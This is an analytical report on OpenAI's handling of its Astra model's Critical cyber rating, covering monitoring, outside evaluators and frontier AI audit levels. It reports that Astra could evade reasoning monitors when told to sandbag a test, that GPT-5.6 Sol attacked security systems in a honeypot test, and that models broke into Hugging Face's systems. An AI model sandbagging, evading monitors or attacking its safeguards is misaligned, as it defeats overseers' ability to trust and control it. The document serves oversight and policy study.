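|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Could not rule out that Astra was Critical | Isolated test environments; tighter limits on network and tool access; stronger protection for the weights; a pause in any Astra work that did not meet the new requirements |
| 18 August | Described a wider slowdown in training | Disclosure of a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning; largest planned run still on hold; details of the new monitoring |
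| 28 August | Restarted the large run under new security requirements | Some smaller experimental runs still on hold |
| 1 September | Astra met the Critical threshold; safeguards were good enough for release | Most advanced cyber features reserved at first for a small group of testers |
| 3 September | Released Astra | Stricter refusals; automatic monitoring of most work in which Astra uses tools |

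Some entries in the table had causes other than the rating. OpenAI began the two-week pause after its models, not including Astra, broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. The company kept the largest run on hold for longer while it gathered evidence about its models' behaviour and set higher standards for the training environment.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. Simple detectors check every token a model produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI already required this system when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools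 in training or evaluations. On 7 August it extended the requirement to all other use of Astra with tools.

OpenAI restarted the large run four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. The restart is consistent with OpenAI's rule on safeguards during development if the new safeguards were adequate by then, but outsiders could not check whether they were.

The release depended on a separate finding that the safeguards were good enough. Besides being more resistant to jailbreaks, Astra did well on a "honeypot" test, in which a model can attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of trials and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in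 other settings.

The system card also reports that when OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test without being caught, it could evade the monitors that read its reasoning. This doesn't weaken the cyber rating, because a model can't fake a working exploit, but it matters more where Astra scored below a threshold. In automated AI research, for example, Astra fixed 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, below the score OpenAI associates with High. OpenAI has no evidence that Astra held back on that test, but its monitors would be less likely to detect it if a future model did.

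The restrictions on the released model hindered people who defend computer systems. Security staff often write a trial exploit to see whether a flaw is serious. With the ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for approved defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses.

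### Acting without proof

For 25 days, OpenAI held that Astra might be Critical. Anthropic had faced similar uncertainty in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections. It had not established that the model had crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but unlike with earlier models, it could not clearly rule this out. Anthropic called the decision precautionary and provisional.

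Both companies reversed the usual burden of proof by requiring staff to strengthen the model's safeguards unless they had evidence that it was safe. Anthropic applied this rule at release, whereas OpenAI applied it during development and so had to interrupt its own research. OpenAI settled the question within a month. Anthropic's precaution became permanent, and its current policy still commits the company to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections.

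A critic could object that such a rule makes the inventory a record of caution instead of measurement. If one model is rated High because it passed difficult tests and another because its developer was cautious, the two ratings don't mean the same thing. An analyst studying progress might mistake a change in the developer's caution for a change in its models. The rule also makes ratings depend on the quality of the tests. A developer with poor tests may be unable to rule out anything, while one with better tests could show that an equally capable model is safe.

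Another objection is that unnecessary restrictions send customers, including defenders, to other companies' models. But an alarming rating can be good publicity, so a developer may not always be reluctant to announce one.

The case for acting early depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the chance that the model is above the threshold, H the harm that safeguards would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the safeguards. Acting is worthwhile if:

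p × H > C

If the harm would be ten times the cost, the developer should act once the chance that the model is above the threshold exceeds 10%. In the earlier example of a rule-out test, staff put that chance at 28% after the model passed, so they should act even though the model is probably below the threshold.

If OpenAI had waited for its final assessment, it would have kept developing Astra for more than three weeks without some of the controls that a Critical model requires. Tighter controls in September could not have undone a theft of the weights or a harmful action by the model in August.

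The objection is strong against an inventory that records only the rating, but much weaker if the developer separately records the test results, its conclusion and its response. OpenAI did this fairly well for Astra. It first said that it couldn't rule out Critical, and later said that the model had reached it. Its reference to a model "treated as" High in February is less clear. An entry marked "not ruled out" also needs a date by which staff will try to settle the question, or the precaution may stay in place long after everyone has forgotten the reason for it.

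The rule may even improve measurement, because a developer that must apply safeguards whenever its tests are inconclusive has a reason to build better tests. This works only if someone can tell an inconclusive test from a reassuring one, and for most of Astra's history OpenAI's own staff made that judgment.

### What government testers can see

Government institutes are the most obvious outside check on a cyber rating because they don't depend on the developer for income and may know about attacks that companies have not seen. On 7 August, OpenAI promised to work with relevant government agencies on testing Astra. AISI independently measured what the model could do with its safeguards switched off.

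AISI published its Zero Energy results on 1 December, almost three months after Astra's release, so readers in September could not use them to judge OpenAI's decision. Such a test covers only the version AISI receives. It doesn't show how an earlier checkpoint behaved in training, or whether the company followed its own rules when it restarted a run.

When OpenAI first reported its concerns about Astra, the US government was still working out how to evaluate models before release. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), officials had just briefed some companies on an evaluation process, but had not settled how long a review would take or who would have access to the models. OpenAI has since argued, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part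 II*, for stronger public institutions to carry out pre-release evaluations.

### Assessors inside the company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model miss the risks of using it inside the company before release. They also miss risks that depend on the company's procedures, for example, on whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Apollo, which tests models for deception, therefore wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees.

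In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced a pilot with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine human control. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers.

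These assessors can see checkpoints, training data and monitoring records. No government institute has described using such material in a public report on Astra. But the assessors' work concerns alignment and monitoring, so none of the four will check whether the cyber rating was right.

Their access is also narrower than an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seem able to talk to staff and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also includes OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time.

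Apollo can publish something it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but concluded that the pilot did not fulfil Altman's promise. That seems right, though Apollo's freedom to describe its own limits is still valuable because readers will at least learn which questions it could not answer.

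OpenAI may also give outsiders more to examine. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a document for the August restart would have given an assessor specific claims to test.

### Anthropic's outside reviewers

Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a Risk Report in only two cases. The first is when the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its automated research threshold and the public version also leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge the company's conclusions. The second is when Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for a review.

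A result like Astra's would not trigger the requirement, because Anthropic's thresholds do not include cybersecurity. The company also decides itself whether a model has crossed the research threshold, so an error could prevent the review that might have caught it. The Trust's power to ask for a review partly remedies this. Anthropic has also sought reviews voluntarily, and says it is working to make them a regular practice.

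When a review does take place, the reviewers receive a far less redacted report than the public, with only legally necessary redactions, within a week of its going to Anthropic's board. They assess the company's evidence and reasoning, and whether its public redactions were justified. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. But the policy doesn't guarantee reviewers access to the models, so they may be unable to tell whether a low test score came from weak elicitation.

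About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it followed its main procedures. The check could reveal a missed deadline, but it is not meant to judge whether a rating was correct.

### From annual audits to continuous verification

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors can review past decisions and check whether a company followed its framework. But Astra went from a first warning to general release in 27 days, so an annual audit would usually come after a decision like that had been made. It could then influence the decision only if the company had expected the auditor to examine it.

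How much an audit can establish depends on what the auditor is allowed to see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear. The paper's cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Usually a few weeks; use of several model versions and limited internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed models | $300,000 to $600,000 |
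| AAL-2 | At least several months; internal documents, staff interviews and deeper access to models | Careless practice; selective reporting of test results | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to models, records and decisions | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
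| AAL-4 | Continuous verification, including checks on hardware | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

For Astra, an AAL-1 auditor could have run separate cyber tests before release. An AAL-2 auditor could have repeated some of OpenAI's own tests, read the records of the decision, and checked that OpenAI released the version it had tested. At AAL-3, the auditor would have followed the decision to restart the large run as OpenAI made it. AAL-4 is for situations where nobody can assume the developer is honest, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

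Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be practical by the middle of the year, with investment in standard methods and in protecting trade secrets. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

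They also propose that every audit finding state the conditions under which it holds, and lapse automatically when those conditions change. For example, if an auditor had approved OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol in June on the condition that no internal model showed signs of Critical capability, the approval would have lapsed on 7 August. OpenAI would then have needed a new one before it could present Astra's safeguards as independently checked.
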